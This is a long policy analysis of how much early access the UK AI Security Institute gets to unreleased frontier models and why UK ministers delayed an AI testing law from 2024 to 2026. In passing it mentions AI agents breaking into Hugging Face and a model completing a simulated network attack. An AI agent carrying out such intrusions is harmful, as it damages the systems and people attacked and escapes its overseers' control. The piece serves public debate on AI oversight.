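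AISI has also tested models with safeguards off, which an ordinary customer could not do. In July 2026 it ran hacking tests on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol after disabling the companies' filters against cyberattacks, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026). Mythos 5 was already out by then, so the best access does not always come before release.

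### Google and Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google DeepMind, the only company Politico had credited with giving early access, was also the subject of the clearest dispute of 2025. It released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March without a safety report, calling the release experimental. It published a short document about three weeks later and a fuller one on 28 April, which mentioned outside testers without naming them.

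On 29 August, 60 MPs and peers from several parties accused Google of breaking its word, in an open letter organised by the campaign group PauseAI UK. MLex's *Google DeepMind accused of breaking AI safety commitments by UK lawmakers* reports that they based the accusation on the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, particularly those on transparency, which Google had signed at Seoul in 2024. The signatories objected to the late safety report and to Google's failure to say whether government testers had been involved.

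Google DeepMind told Time magazine that it was fulfilling its commitments. It said its models went through rigorous checks, including by AISI, and that Gemini 2.5 was "no exception". But Time established that the company had shared the model with AISI only after its release on 25 March. The company gave no exact date, so the public doesn't know whether AISI waited days or weeks.

The signatories had a good case on transparency. At Seoul the companies promised to explain how governments and other outsiders take part in their testing, but it took five months and a journalist's question to get that explanation for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Their case on access was weaker, because Google had never promised in writing to give AISI every model before release. The Seoul text included the qualifiers "as appropriate" and "if at all", so Google could say it had complied with the wording, even though it had done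 much less than most people believed it had agreed to.

Calling the release experimental is a weak defence for Google. The public could use the model from 25 March, and the label would not have deterred anyone who wanted to misuse it. Testing before release achieves very little if a developer can avoid early testing by launching a model first as an experiment and later as a finished product.

By contrast, when Google launched its next major model, Gemini 3, in November 2025, it announced that AISI had received early access. Three weeks later it signed the agreement promising AISI "priority technical access" to its frontier models. The letter may have had some effect, but Google was presumably already negotiating the agreement and may have been planning to share Gemini 3 anyway.

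### In 2026 ministers claimed nearly complete access

Narayan made the strongest claim about access on 8 July 2026, before Liam Byrne's committee, then called the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee. According to the transcript, *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce* (2026), he said that Britain was the only country outside the United States with access to the unreleased models of Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI. Charlie Maynard, a Liberal Democrat MP, asked whether that meant all the models or only some. Narayan said he did not know about the first generation, but that AISI had recently evaluated "all the core frontier models" from these companies.

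This claim is much stronger than any ministers could have made in 2024, but it is hard to check because Narayan did not explain which models are "core" or what period "recent" covers. If that period began after March 2025, the claim would be consistent with Google's late delivery of Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Maynard then raised two problems with the latest tests. AISI could not verify how well the final configuration of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 worked. For Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, it had produced only interim results, from what he called "a compressed testing window". Narayan disputed the idea that AISI had not evaluated the models, pointed to the companies' own safety documents, and offered to send the committee more detail. He also said that Britain first saw the models "well before deployment".

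Both men could be right about GPT-5.5. AISI may have run dozens of tests on an early version and then had no time to check the released version with its final safeguards. It would still have had real access, but not to the version that matters most for judging whether the safeguards work. The two accounts of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are harder to reconcile, because testers who get a model well before launch should not have to stop at interim results. Byrne had said earlier in the hearing that the United States had recently delayed Britain's access to some advanced models. This might explain the short window, though neither he nor Narayan made the connection.

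Narayan called the arrangement "this very tenuous ability that we have", and said Britain had kept it through the skill of AISI's staff rather than through statute. He meant this as a warning against changing a system that worked, but a supporter of a law could use the same words to argue that Britain should not depend on such an arrangement.

### Almost nothing is known about Meta, xAI and Chinese developers

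On 20 May 2026 Narayan told the Commons that AISI was one of the only labs in the world to have engaged with "all the frontier companies" before they deployed their models, including Anthropic on its Mythos model (Parallel Parliament). Seven weeks later he named only Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI. He may not regard Meta and xAI as frontier companies, although both endorsed the Bletchley testing statement. Or he may have chosen "engaged" because it covers conversations as well as tests.

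Politico reported in April 2024 that Meta had given AISI nothing before release, and Meta's position since then is unknown. For years, pre-release access mattered less in practice for Meta than for other companies, because Meta published the weights of its Llama models and AISI could download them on launch day. But if AISI found a problem after launch, Meta could not withdraw weights that people had already downloaded, so early testing is most valuable for open-weight models.

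The record for xAI, Elon Musk's company, is no better. In the same Commons session Anneliese Dodds, a Labour MP, said that AISI's analysis of models before release had not prevented xAI's Grok from producing over 3 million sexualised images. She was talking about AISI's work in general, so her question doesn't establish that AISI had tested Grok. Narayan replied that many of the images were illegal, but did not say whether AISI had ever received the model. That makes Grok a poor example for either side, since the episode would be an argument for compulsory access if AISI had not received the model, but would show that access alone was not enough if it had.

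Microsoft's case is a little clearer. CEPA counts it among the companies that share models with AISI but doesn't name any of the models. Amazon, Inflection AI and Mistral also endorsed the Bletchley statement, but there is no public record of whether they have shared models with AISI.

There is no public report of a Chinese company giving AISI a model before release, although Zhipu AI signed the Seoul commitments. Many of the best Chinese models have open weights, so AISI can examine them after release in more depth than it can an American model that runs on the company's own computers. Narayan told Byrne's committee that these models were spreading and that Britain had no statutory power over them. He concluded that the country had to strengthen its defences because it could not rely on testing alone.

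### The record model by model

The table lists the disputed cases and the best-documented ones. "Yes" means AISI had some access before release, from a few days with an early version to months with the safeguards off.

| Model | Developer | Release | Did AISI have it beforehand? | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini (version unknown) | Google DeepMind | Unknown | Yes, reportedly | Politico |
| Claude 3 | Anthropic | March 2024 | No, reportedly | AI Safety Newsletter |
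| Llama 3 | Meta | April 2024 | Apparently not | Inferred from Politico |
| GPT-4o | OpenAI | May 2024 | Unknown | None |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Anthropic | June 2024 | Yes | Anthropic |
| o1-preview | OpenAI | September 2024 | Yes, a research version | OpenAI |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (upgraded) | Anthropic | October 2024 | Yes | Joint UK–US report |
| o1 | OpenAI | December 2024 | Yes | Joint UK–US report |
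| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google DeepMind | March 2025 | No, only afterwards | Google DeepMind, to Time |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | August 2025 | Yes, for tests of biological safeguards | OpenAI |
| Gemini 3 | Google DeepMind | November 2025 | Yes | Google |
| Mythos | Anthropic | Spring 2026, to selected partners | AISI "engaged" with Anthropic; extent unknown | Parallel Parliament |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | By July 2026 | Yes, but AISI could not verify the final configuration | House of Commons Business and Trade Committee |
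| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Anthropic | By July 2026 | Yes, but for a short time | House of Commons Business and Trade Committee |
| Later Meta models | Meta | Various | Unknown | None |
| Grok models | xAI | Various | Unknown | None |
| Chinese models | Various | Various | Unknown; no public report of it | None |

Even this partial record helps to estimate q, the chance that some company withholds an important model in a given year when no law requires access. This reportedly happened in 2024 with Claude 3 and Llama 3. It happened in 2025 with Gemini 2.5 Pro, and again in September 2026, when Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 without giving it to AISI first. An estimate of 20 per cent looks much too low. If q were 80 per cent and a law prevented half the refusals, the law would improve access if its chance of causing a company to withhold a model were below 40 per cent.

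Three years is a short period to judge from, and the cases are not equally serious. In early 2024 AISI was only a few months old and still working out its methods, so a company might reasonably have hesitated to make a launch depend on it. AISI did eventually get access to Gemini 2.5 Pro. But these are only the cases that became public, so the true number could be higher and can hardly be much lower.

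People also seem to be forgetting the earlier cases. Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, wrote that Anthropic had never before left AISI out of pre-release testing. That cannot be right if Politico's account of Claude 3 was accurate. It may well be right for the period since June 2024, which would make Anthropic's record in those two years better than Google's.

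### Why outsiders cannot complete the table

Government policy is the main obstacle to knowing how much access the companies gave. In January 2026 an MP or peer noted that AISI had received Gemini 3 early, and asked whether it had also received the latest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta before their release. Narayan replied that the government does not give "a running commentary" on which models it has access to, because of commercial and security sensitivities (Parallel Parliament). Six months later, when the information supported the government's argument, he told Byrne's committee that AISI had evaluated all the recent core models from three companies, including two that the MP or peer had asked about in January.

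Ministers have a stronger case for withholding what the tests found. In May 2024 Viscount Camrose, then a minister in the same department, told the Lords that the AI Security Institute (AISI) would publish its findings only where concerns about proprietary, sensitive and national security information allowed (Parallel Parliament). AISI gave the same reason in its review of its first year. A full account of how a model helped someone make a toxin would help others trying to make one. But AISI could publish the date it received each model, and whether the company switched off the filters, a few months after each launch without helping a criminal or a competitor.

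The safety documents that companies publish at launch provide some of the missing information, but the companies choose what goes in them. A company gains credibility by reporting that it gave AISI early access, and has reason to leave out a refusal. When a document doesn't mention AISI, readers can't tell whether the company refused, AISI was too busy to test the model, or the two agreed to keep the work private. The "yes" rows in the table are therefore more reliable than the gaps, and counting only the companies' announcements would overestimate how often AISI gets early access.

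Parliament has not been able to find out much more. Select committees can question AISI's staff in private, which ought to meet most of the objections about secrecy. But on 7 September 2026 Byrne's committee, the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee, wrote to AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, to ask for an urgent meeting. In the letter, *Business and Trade Committee meeting* (2026), it complained that it had first asked to meet the institute in July and had waited almost two months without confirmation.

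## Why each government postponed the bill

Rishi Sunak never promised a bill, so he had none to postpone. Labour ministers postponed theirs repeatedly between July 2024 and December 2026, under Keir Starmer and then Andy Burnham. If voluntary access took the place of a law, we would expect them to have cited it each time, but for most of that period they gave other reasons or none. Ministers seldom announce delays, and several of the explanations come from politicians and officials who spoke to newspapers anonymously, so it matters who gave each reason and whether they were named.

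### July 2024: a promise without a bill

Starmer's government had been in office for 12 days when the King read out its programme on 17 July 2024. It listed about 40 bills, including two from Peter Kyle's technology department, on data and cyber security. The government promised only to "seek to establish the appropriate legislation" on frontier AI.

Ministers didn't explain why they left the bill out of the King's Speech, and nobody cited voluntary access to models as a reason. Ministers probably had nothing ready. Kyle's account of what the law would do had changed since February, and 12 days was too short for civil servants to turn a campaign promise into a policy and for lawyers to draft it. Ministers could still have introduced the bill later in the session, which lasted almost 22 months, because a bill doesn't have to be mentioned in the King's Speech.

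On 26 July Kyle said the government remained "committed to bringing forward AI legislation". More than a year later, the PoliticsHome opinion article *The stakes are too high* (2025) quoted this statement back to his successor. Also on 26 July, Kyle asked Matt Clifford to write a plan for using AI to increase growth. Clifford's plan came out in January 2025, but the government never published the bill.

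### Late 2024: Kyle sets a target

In November 2024, in the week Donald Trump won the American presidential election, Kyle promised to legislate within the next year. The Guardian later reported that ministers had privately hoped to publish the bill before Christmas, but they missed both dates.

Kyle often spoke about access that autumn, but as a basis for legislation. He praised the voluntary code while promising to make it binding, and gave no public sign that he thought access made the bill unnecessary.

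### Early 2025: waiting for Trump

On 13 January 2025 Starmer launched Clifford's plan and said that Britain would test and understand AI before regulating it. Sunak had proposed the same order in 2023, but Starmer's manifesto had promised binding rules. In February Britain and the United States refused to sign the declaration of the Paris AI summit. The British government said the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and dealt too little with national security.

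The Guardian reported on 24 February that ministers had delayed the bill because they wanted to align with the Trump administration, and that the bill was not expected before the summer. Unnamed Labour sources told the paper that ministers were reluctant to make Britain less attractive to AI companies. The government did not publicly admit to a delay, and in a written statement that month it still promised a law.

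The reported reason fits the timing well. Trump had revoked President Biden's executive order on AI in January, his vice-president had spoken in Paris against excessive regulation, and Britain was hoping to escape American tariffs. But a Labour source had some incentive to blame Trump, because doing so was less embarrassing than admitting that the government still hadn't decided what it wanted. Both explanations could be true, since a government without a settled policy could easily postpone the bill if an ally objected.

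Starmer came closest to citing access as a reason for postponing the bill when he spoke about testing first. He argued that Britain should learn more before writing rules, which requires access, but he didn't say that access had made the rules unnecessary.

### June 2025: a short bill becomes a long one

In June the Guardian reported that the bill would be delayed again, by at least a year. Kyle had decided to replace the short bill on frontier models with a "comprehensive" one that would also cover copyright, and it would not be ready before the next King's Speech. A government source told the newspaper that the bill could be used to settle the copyright dispute.

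That dispute was about whether AI companies could train models on books, music and other creative work without permission. It had held up the government's data bill for months, because the House of Lords kept adding protections for artists and ministers kept removing them. The promise to return to copyright in a future bill may have been sincere, but it was also useful to ministers, who needed peers to give way. The data bill became law less than two weeks after the Guardian's report.

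Combining testing and copyright in one bill was a bad way to get a safety law quickly. The short bill would have affected a handful of companies, most of which said they could accept legislation. The technology industry disagreed with the music, film and publishing industries over copyright, and Kyle had now made the legislation on testing wait until they agreed. Nobody is reported to have cited voluntary pre-release access as a reason for the delay.

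### Liz Kendall drops the long bill too

In September 2025 Starmer replaced Kyle with Liz Kendall and made Kanishka Narayan AI minister. By November the government would no longer give a date for the bill. A minister told the Lords, "I cannot confirm the timing of any such Bill", according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence Legislation* (2025).

Kendall went further on 3 December, in a hearing transcribed in the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Work of the Secretary of State* (2025). Chi Onwurah, the chair, asked whether an AI bill would arrive before the government's fund for AI assurance (checking AI products for customers), due in the spring. Kendall said she was thinking more about particular areas that might need action than about "a big all-encompassing Bill", which Onwurah said sounded like a no.

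Kyle's original bill covered one specific area, but he dropped it in favour of an all-encompassing bill. Kendall then dropped the all-encompassing bill because she preferred measures for specific areas. Her reason would also have supported returning to the original short bill, but she didn't mention that option.

Kendall had asked officials whether the Online Safety Act covered all AI chatbots, learned that it didn't, and told the committee she would legislate if necessary. Narayan described the same approach to the Joint Committee on Human Rights in February 2026. He said ministers looked for harms that people were suffering and closed the gaps they found. Onwurah asked him whether the government had finished the analysis of gaps in AI regulation that MPs had requested in 2023. He said he had not seen a single review of that kind.

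This method suits chatbots that encourage self-harm, because ministers can meet the victims' families, as Kendall and Narayan had done over other online harms. It is not much use for harms that haven't happened yet. Narayan seemed comfortable with that limit. He called the discussion at Bletchley "a very insular, elite conversation" about very long-term risk and preferred the recent summit in India, where governments had talked about harms people were already experiencing.

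Access also first appeared in arguments against new powers at this time. In a written answer after the December hearing, available on Parallel Parliament, the government declined to "speculate on legislation", listed existing laws that apply to AI, and added that AISI had deepened the government's understanding of the risks. In February, Narayan cited AISI's unparalleled access as his reason for not changing its legal status. He also argued that the government could regulate quickly if things went wrong, according to *How AI sovereignty has eclipsed safety as UK government's prime concern* (Hersey, 2026).

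Ministers can move quickly when they have a draft bill ready. Without one, they are more likely to move as slowly as they did on the cyber security bill. The government listed that bill in July 2024 and took 16 months to bring it to Parliament, even though it had no prominent opponents.

### May 2026: a King's Speech without an AI bill

In March 2026 the government also paused its plans to change copyright law. Kendall had promised a full report by 18 March, two months before the next King's Speech. Copyright had supposedly delayed the safety measures, so with it on hold, ministers could have revived the short bill. But the speech on 13 May included no AI bill.

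A week later Anneliese Dodds asked whether it was time to review the voluntary approach, pointing out that even Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, now wanted compulsory vetting. According to Westminster Brief, Narayan answered that he had "ongoing conversations on further policy". Within weeks the Lords were debating their own AI regulation bill. One peer proposed that a cross-party committee of both Houses take evidence on a bill's proposals, as he had helped to do for the Communications Act 2003 (Westminster Brief). Such a committee might have helped the competing campaigners agree on a single proposal.

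On 18 September 2026 the Guardian reported that Starmer's government had been working on compulsory pre-release tests, but that the work lapsed in the government's last months. If so, some officials were preparing to make access compulsory shortly before or after Narayan told MPs that AISI's design needed no reform. His testimony may therefore not represent the government's whole view.

The prime minister's departure is enough to explain why the work stopped. An outgoing government can't easily commit to a contentious bill, and a new prime minister will want to examine it himself. By early July Burnham's team was preparing to take over, and at a hearing of the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee, Liam Byrne cited a Financial Times report that the team was worried about a "US-centric model" of AI. That week, when Onwurah asked Kendall for her most significant achievements, Kendall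 named money for British AI companies and chips, a ban on social media for under-16s, and her work for women in science and technology, but did not mention frontier AI rules, according to the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Work of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology* (2026).

### Burnham abolishes the department

Burnham abolished DSIT on 21 July, after his first cabinet reshuffle. Critics objected at once, and one called the change a "phenomenal waste of time", which Koopman (2026) used as her headline. Ball (2026), in *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance*, wrote that the Prime Minister had scattered responsibility for technology across government and that experts were divided about the change. Burnham's priorities were the cost of living, social care and moving power to the regions.

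Seven weeks later the reorganisation was still unfinished. Koopman (2026), in *Government admits Burnham's Whitehall shake-up leaves tech policy in limbo*, reported that ministers had admitted that parts of the old department had not been assigned to a new one. The address on Onwurah's House of Commons letter of 4 September shows that Narayan now belonged to both the Cabinet Office, which had AISI, and the business department. Onwurah congratulated him on a promotion that let him attend Cabinet. AI was therefore better represented at the top of government than before, but a bill team would have had to work out which department was responsible for the bill.

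Pressure for a law had grown because OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face that summer. The Labour MP Alex Sobel was due to present a bill on 8 September to ban the development of superintelligence. *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reported that the government would not support the bill but was "exploring" narrower action on national security risks. Narayan told Reuters that he would look at compulsory testing if regulation came to seem the right mechanism, but that he didn't want to end up "obsessing only with the mechanism". He also called Britain's access before release "really, really unique" in the interview, which ITPro summarised in *UK could consider regulation amidst growing 'rogue AI' concerns*.

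Under Burnham, Narayan also said that "nothing is off the table" and "We will legislate wherever necessary". Neither statement commits the government to introducing a bill. The second suggests a test, but he did not say what would make legislation necessary. Breese reported in October that the government was struggling to agree how far the rules should go and which risks they should address.

### December 2026: Reynolds says no

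By early December Burnham was warning that AI could develop faster than people could control it, and PoliticsHome's *Where Are The Political Dividing Lines Being Drawn On AI?* (2026) examined where the parties stood. Speaking on the BBC two days after that article appeared, Jonathan Reynolds, the Business Secretary, rejected the idea of a law. Corbett reported him as saying that Britain could not use domestic legislation to slow the most advanced AI, and that it might lose access to frontier models if it legislated. Constantin's *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could’* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that he thought a legal duty to allow testing would be counter-productive.

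This was the clearest refusal any minister had given, though it came in a television interview, not a policy document. Only unnamed officials expressed the narrower fear about AISI's early access to models.

The table separates what ministers said publicly from what newspapers learned from unnamed people.

| Date | What happened | Reason given publicly | Reason reported | Did anyone cite access? |
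|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | Ministers promise legislation but list no bill | None | None | No |
| Late 2024 | Kyle promises a law within a year; a private Christmas target passes | None | None at the time | Yes, as the basis for a law |
| Early 2025 | Ministers put the bill back to at least the summer | None; officially still coming | Aligning with Trump; keeping Britain attractive to AI companies | Indirectly: Starmer wants to test before regulating |
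| June 2025 | Kyle swaps the short bill for a long one, at least a year later | A "comprehensive" bill is better | It could settle the copyright dispute | No |
| September 2025 to March 2026 | Kendall drops the long bill | Better to act in specific areas | Growth and sovereignty rank above safety | Yes: Narayan, on AISI's legal status |
| 13 May 2026 | The King's Speech has no AI bill | None | None | Not in connection with the speech |
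| Spring to summer 2026 | Work on compulsory tests lapses | None; ministers had not announced it | It lapsed in Starmer's last months | Not as far as is known |
| July to November 2026 | Burnham abolishes DSIT; ministers consider options | International agreement first; "nothing is off the table" | Ministers disagree about how far to go | Yes: Narayan calls it unique |
| 6 December 2026 | Reynolds rejects a law | Britain could lose the models; no country can do it alone | AISI could lose its early access | Yes, as the main reason |

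### The case that access made no difference

Even if AISI had never tested a model, the bill would probably not have moved faster at any point before 2026. Trump would still have won in November 2024, Britain would still have needed a trade deal, peers would still have fought over copyright, and Starmer would still have wanted growth above almost everything else.

American pressure is the strongest part of this case. Kendall's department was responsible for the medicines industry as well as AI, and in July 2026 MPs questioned her about a deal that protected British drug exports from American tariffs for three years. Her most senior official, Emran Mian, estimated the cost at about £1 billion, mostly because the health service would approve more new medicines. A study in the BMJ, a medical journal, estimated nearly nine times that, which he disputed. A government willing to pay £1 billion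 to avoid one quarrel with Washington would be reluctant to start another over a testing law aimed almost entirely at American companies. In February, Lord Rook had asked Narayan about rumours that Britain was distancing itself from other countries because it wanted a technology deal. Narayan replied that he was working with many governments.

Growth was another reason for the delay. In December 2025 Kendall told MPs, "My No. 1 priority is growth", and said her priorities were completely in line with Kyle's. Other governments were also becoming less willing to regulate AI. The European Commission proposed delaying parts of its AI Act in November 2025.

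Parliamentary time was also short. The government's digital identity scheme, which Burnham later scrapped, was likely to need its own Act, and Kendall expected the Online Safety Act to take until autumn 2027 to come fully into force. Responsibility for the bill also kept changing, with two technology secretaries in two years before the technology department ceased to exist.

The bill faced so many obstacles that removing one would hardly have improved its chances. As an invented example, if five causes (American pressure, copyright, growth, parliamentary time and changes of minister) each independently had a 40 per cent chance of stopping the bill in a given year, its chance of getting past all five would be 0.6 to the power of five, or about 8 per cent. Voluntary access, as a sixth obstacle of the same size, would lower that to about 5 per cent, so abolishing it would improve the bill's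 chances by about three percentage points.

Yet the same government found time to take on American technology companies when it wanted to. It banned social media companies from serving under-16s, and Kendall was giving technology companies three months to stop children taking or sharing nude pictures of themselves, and threatening to legislate if they did not. Meta probably disliked the ban, but neither Washington nor the growth agenda prevented it. Even California, where most of the frontier companies are based, passed a short frontier AI law in September 2025.

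Kendall explained the ban by saying that parents had been "crying out for help". The frontier AI bill seems to have lacked such urgent public demand. Surveys found large majorities in favour of stronger AI rules, but people can agree with a survey question without writing to their MP. There were also few incidents to write about until the summer of 2026. I think this lack of urgency explains more of the delay than trade or parliamentary time does, because it explains why those obstacles stopped this bill and not the others.

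Access could have added to that lack of urgency by making ministers feel that somebody competent was dealing with the problem. But ministers were already in no hurry when they published the March 2023 white paper, before any company had pledged access.

### Access became a reason late

In late 2024, when the bill was closest to publication, Kyle used voluntary access as an argument for legislating. Ministers postponed the bill in early 2025 and again in June 2025, but none of them is known to have used access as an argument against new powers until 2026. Some critics think access displaced the law, but that argument can't have caused the 2025 delays unless ministers were already using it privately.

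Ministers may have worried about losing AISI's access to models without saying so. They might have avoided telling companies how much Britain depended on their goodwill, and the newspapers' sources may have mentioned only the more dramatic reasons. The fear of making Britain less attractive to AI companies, which the Guardian reported in February 2025, might have covered AISI's access as well as jobs and data centres. The same companies could offer all three, so ministers need not have treated them as separate concerns.

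### Bad news about access did not speed the bill up

Ministers' reactions to reports that access was failing are another test of the claim. The reports should have led them to speed up the bill if they saw access as a substitute for a law, or made them more cautious about legislating if they thought a law might make them lose access.

Politico's report of April 2024 is weak evidence of whether problems with voluntary access led politicians to propose compulsory access. Labour was in opposition, and Kyle had already proposed a statutory code in February, so the report can't have given him the idea. The complaint by 60 MPs and peers about Gemini 2.5 Pro in August 2025 is better evidence, because Labour was by then in government. Starmer changed technology secretary a week later, and by December the new one was ruling out a general AI bill. Nobody in government is known to have responded to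 the complaint by proposing to make access compulsory.

The interruption to AISI's access in September 2026 was more serious, and Narayan's language did soften. In February he had seen no reason to reform AISI, and by 23 September he was ruling nothing out. But the break-ins by AI agents that summer would probably have led him to soften it even if AISI's access had been perfect.

Less than three months later, Reynolds rejected a law because Britain might lose the models. His reason is what one would expect if ministers feared losing their access, and they had more reason to fear this after the White House had interrupted it once. It fits badly with the idea that access had reassured ministers that no law was needed, since the Prime Minister was by then publicly warning that people might lose control of AI.

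### What probably caused each delay

Published documents and the timing of events lead to the conclusion that the government was not ready to introduce the bill in July 2024. Voluntary access to models had nothing to do with the delay. The bill probably slipped past Christmas because the government was still not ready and Trump's victory gave ministers a reason not to hurry.

American pressure is the best explanation for the delay in early 2025. The evidence comes from anonymous sources, but public events are consistent with it, particularly the decision in Paris. Starmer's wish to test AI before regulating it may have made the delay easier to defend.

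The copyright dispute explains both the June 2025 decision to postpone the bill and its timing. Some of the evidence again comes from anonymous sources, but the deadlock in the Lords was public and the government needed a way out of it. The dispute doesn't explain why ministers failed to return to the short bill after pausing their copyright plans in March 2026.

Most of the evidence for Kendall's period, which includes the King's Speech of May 2026, is on the record. Ministers preferred to spend their time on growth and on harms that voters could already see. Voluntary access helped them justify this, and Narayan's testimony suggests that he believed the argument. Access may also have been the deciding factor against restoring the short bill in the spring of 2026. But if the Guardian was right about the work on compulsory tests, at least part of the government was not persuaded.

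That work seems to have lapsed because Starmer was leaving. The reorganisation then delayed the bill by several more months. Nothing known about either event suggests that voluntary access to models was a reason for the delay.

The December 2026 delay has stronger evidence for its cause than any earlier one. On 6 December Reynolds, a Cabinet minister, said on national television that a law might lose Britain access to the models. He may have had other motives, including trade with the United States, but access was the reason he gave. Two years earlier, Kyle had praised the same voluntary arrangements and promised to make them law.

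## Whether a British law would lose access or secure it

In December 2026 Jonathan Reynolds warned that a frontier AI law might lose Britain access to frontier models. Nobody can test that directly, because Britain has never had such a law. But three months earlier, under the voluntary system, AISI had lost early access to at least one major model. There is also some evidence about how often companies have held models back from Britain and the EU, and why.

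### Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 without AISI

On 1 September 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Mythos 5.1 has looser safeguards, and only approved partners can use it, mostly for cyber security and the life sciences. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*, the Financial Times reported about a week later that Anthropic had not given Mythos 5.1 to AISI before launch, although comparable American organisations had received it.

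AISI had good reason to want the new version of Mythos, because testers could have measured how much the model's ability to attack computer networks had grown. In April, AISI had tested a preview of the original, which became the first model to complete the institute's 32-step simulated network attack, succeeding in three of ten tries.

Anthropic did not tell reporters why it had not submitted the model to AISI. Its launch announcement described the model as "only available to a set of US organisations" and promised to work with the US government on including more partners, as Jones (2026) reported in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*. No other British organisation had the model either, so Anthropic had not singled out AISI. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* noted that neither side would say whether AISI would get the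 model later.

That week OpenAI, by contrast, let AISI test GPT-6 Astra before the public release on 3 September, even though OpenAI rates the model's hacking ability as "critical". When Kelly asked about Anthropic, the Cabinet Office mentioned this test and avoided criticising Anthropic. At that point the refusal looked like Anthropic's own choice.

On 24 September Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked both companies to keep new models from AISI until American officials had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) says that a British official confirmed this to Bloomberg the next day. A senior American official told Politico that the aim was to secure American systems before partners received the models. This makes some sense, because a model that finds software vulnerabilities is most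 dangerous before defenders have used it to fix them. It is a weaker reason to withhold the model from an ally's testers, who had just handled Astra.

Kelly (2026), *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, links the request to three models the companies had launched on 22 September. Neither company confirmed that it had withheld them. The evidence on Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 is firmer, because AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged in a letter to Liam Byrne's committee that the institute lacked access to it.

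| Model | Developer | Launch in 2026 | Did AISI have it beforehand? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | 1 September | Unknown |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 1 September, American organisations only | No |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 3 September | Yes |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 22 September | Reportedly not |
| GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | OpenAI | 22 September | Reportedly not |
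| Gemini 4 Argon | Google DeepMind | Autumn | AISI was testing it on 12 October, perhaps after launch |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | Anthropic | 9 November | Not established |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | November | Not established |

### Did Anthropic or Washington decide?

The Financial Times reported that a company had declined to share a model, and Politico reported that a government had asked it not to. Both accounts can be true, but Politico reported only that Anthropic appeared to have agreed to the request so far. Anthropic declined to comment, and OpenAI declined to comment to Bloomberg.

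The American official called the request "our policy with every new frontier model", which seems to conflict with AISI getting Astra before its release. American testers may have finished with Astra first, in which case OpenAI could share it without breaking the policy. Or the policy may have been newer, or applied less consistently, than the official implied.

Events that summer had given both companies reason to take a request seriously. On 12 June the US Department of Commerce barred non-US nationals from using Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and lifted the ban less than three weeks later, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, later told Congress that the department had not needed to consult other agencies first (S&P Global, 2026), so it could cut off Anthropic's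 foreign customers on its own with a letter.

Also in June, the Office of the National Cyber Director and another White House office asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small group of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) described this as the first time the US government had asked an American company to restrict a model before launch. By mid-July the administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI, according to *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026).

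After the export ban in June, Anthropic would probably have treated a request in September almost as an order. Most likely, Washington set the terms and Anthropic accepted them without making the government use its legal powers. The evidence for this is stronger for late September than for the Mythos launch on 1 September, because Politico's report came more than three weeks after the launch. The text and date of the request would settle the question.

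### Access returned in October, without a guarantee

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had dropped its request. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), a Reuters story, adds that OpenAI, Anthropic and the president's representatives did not immediately comment.

Kanishka Narayan confirmed the news the next day in a written statement to Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (Narayan, 2026). He said the government had worked with the labs and Washington "to retain access" to the most powerful models before release. The only model he named was Gemini 4 Argon, which AISI was then testing, and he did not mention Mythos 5.1. Google makes Gemini, but Politico had named only OpenAI and Anthropic as recipients of the request, so his example did not prove that AISI had regained any access it had lost.

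Narayan told Bloomberg he was "very confident" that Britain would be able to test the latest models. But when asked whether the arrangement would last, he said a country relying on other people's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (Stan, 2026, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*).

The interruption probably lasted longer than the usually quoted 17 days, which is only the time between Politico's report and the Telegraph's. Mythos 5.1 had been out for 41 days when Narayan made his statement, and AISI may have received it during that time or may still have been waiting.

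It is also unclear why Washington changed its mind. The Telegraph credited Narayan's lobbying, while Narayan credited a gathering of AI developers the King had hosted at Dumfries House in Scotland. Reuters saw the change as part of a broader softening in the American line on AI safety, noting that two days earlier the president's new AI task force had said developers must report security incidents. If Reuters is right, Britain may have benefited from a change in American politics that it did little to cause.

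Narayan's assurance came four weeks before Anthropic launched Fable 5.2, so it can't establish whether AISI tested that model or GPT-6.2 Astra before release. In early December, British officials were worried that a new regulator might cause AISI to lose its early access to American models, which is indirect evidence that AISI still had that access.

### A British duty would not have been enough by itself

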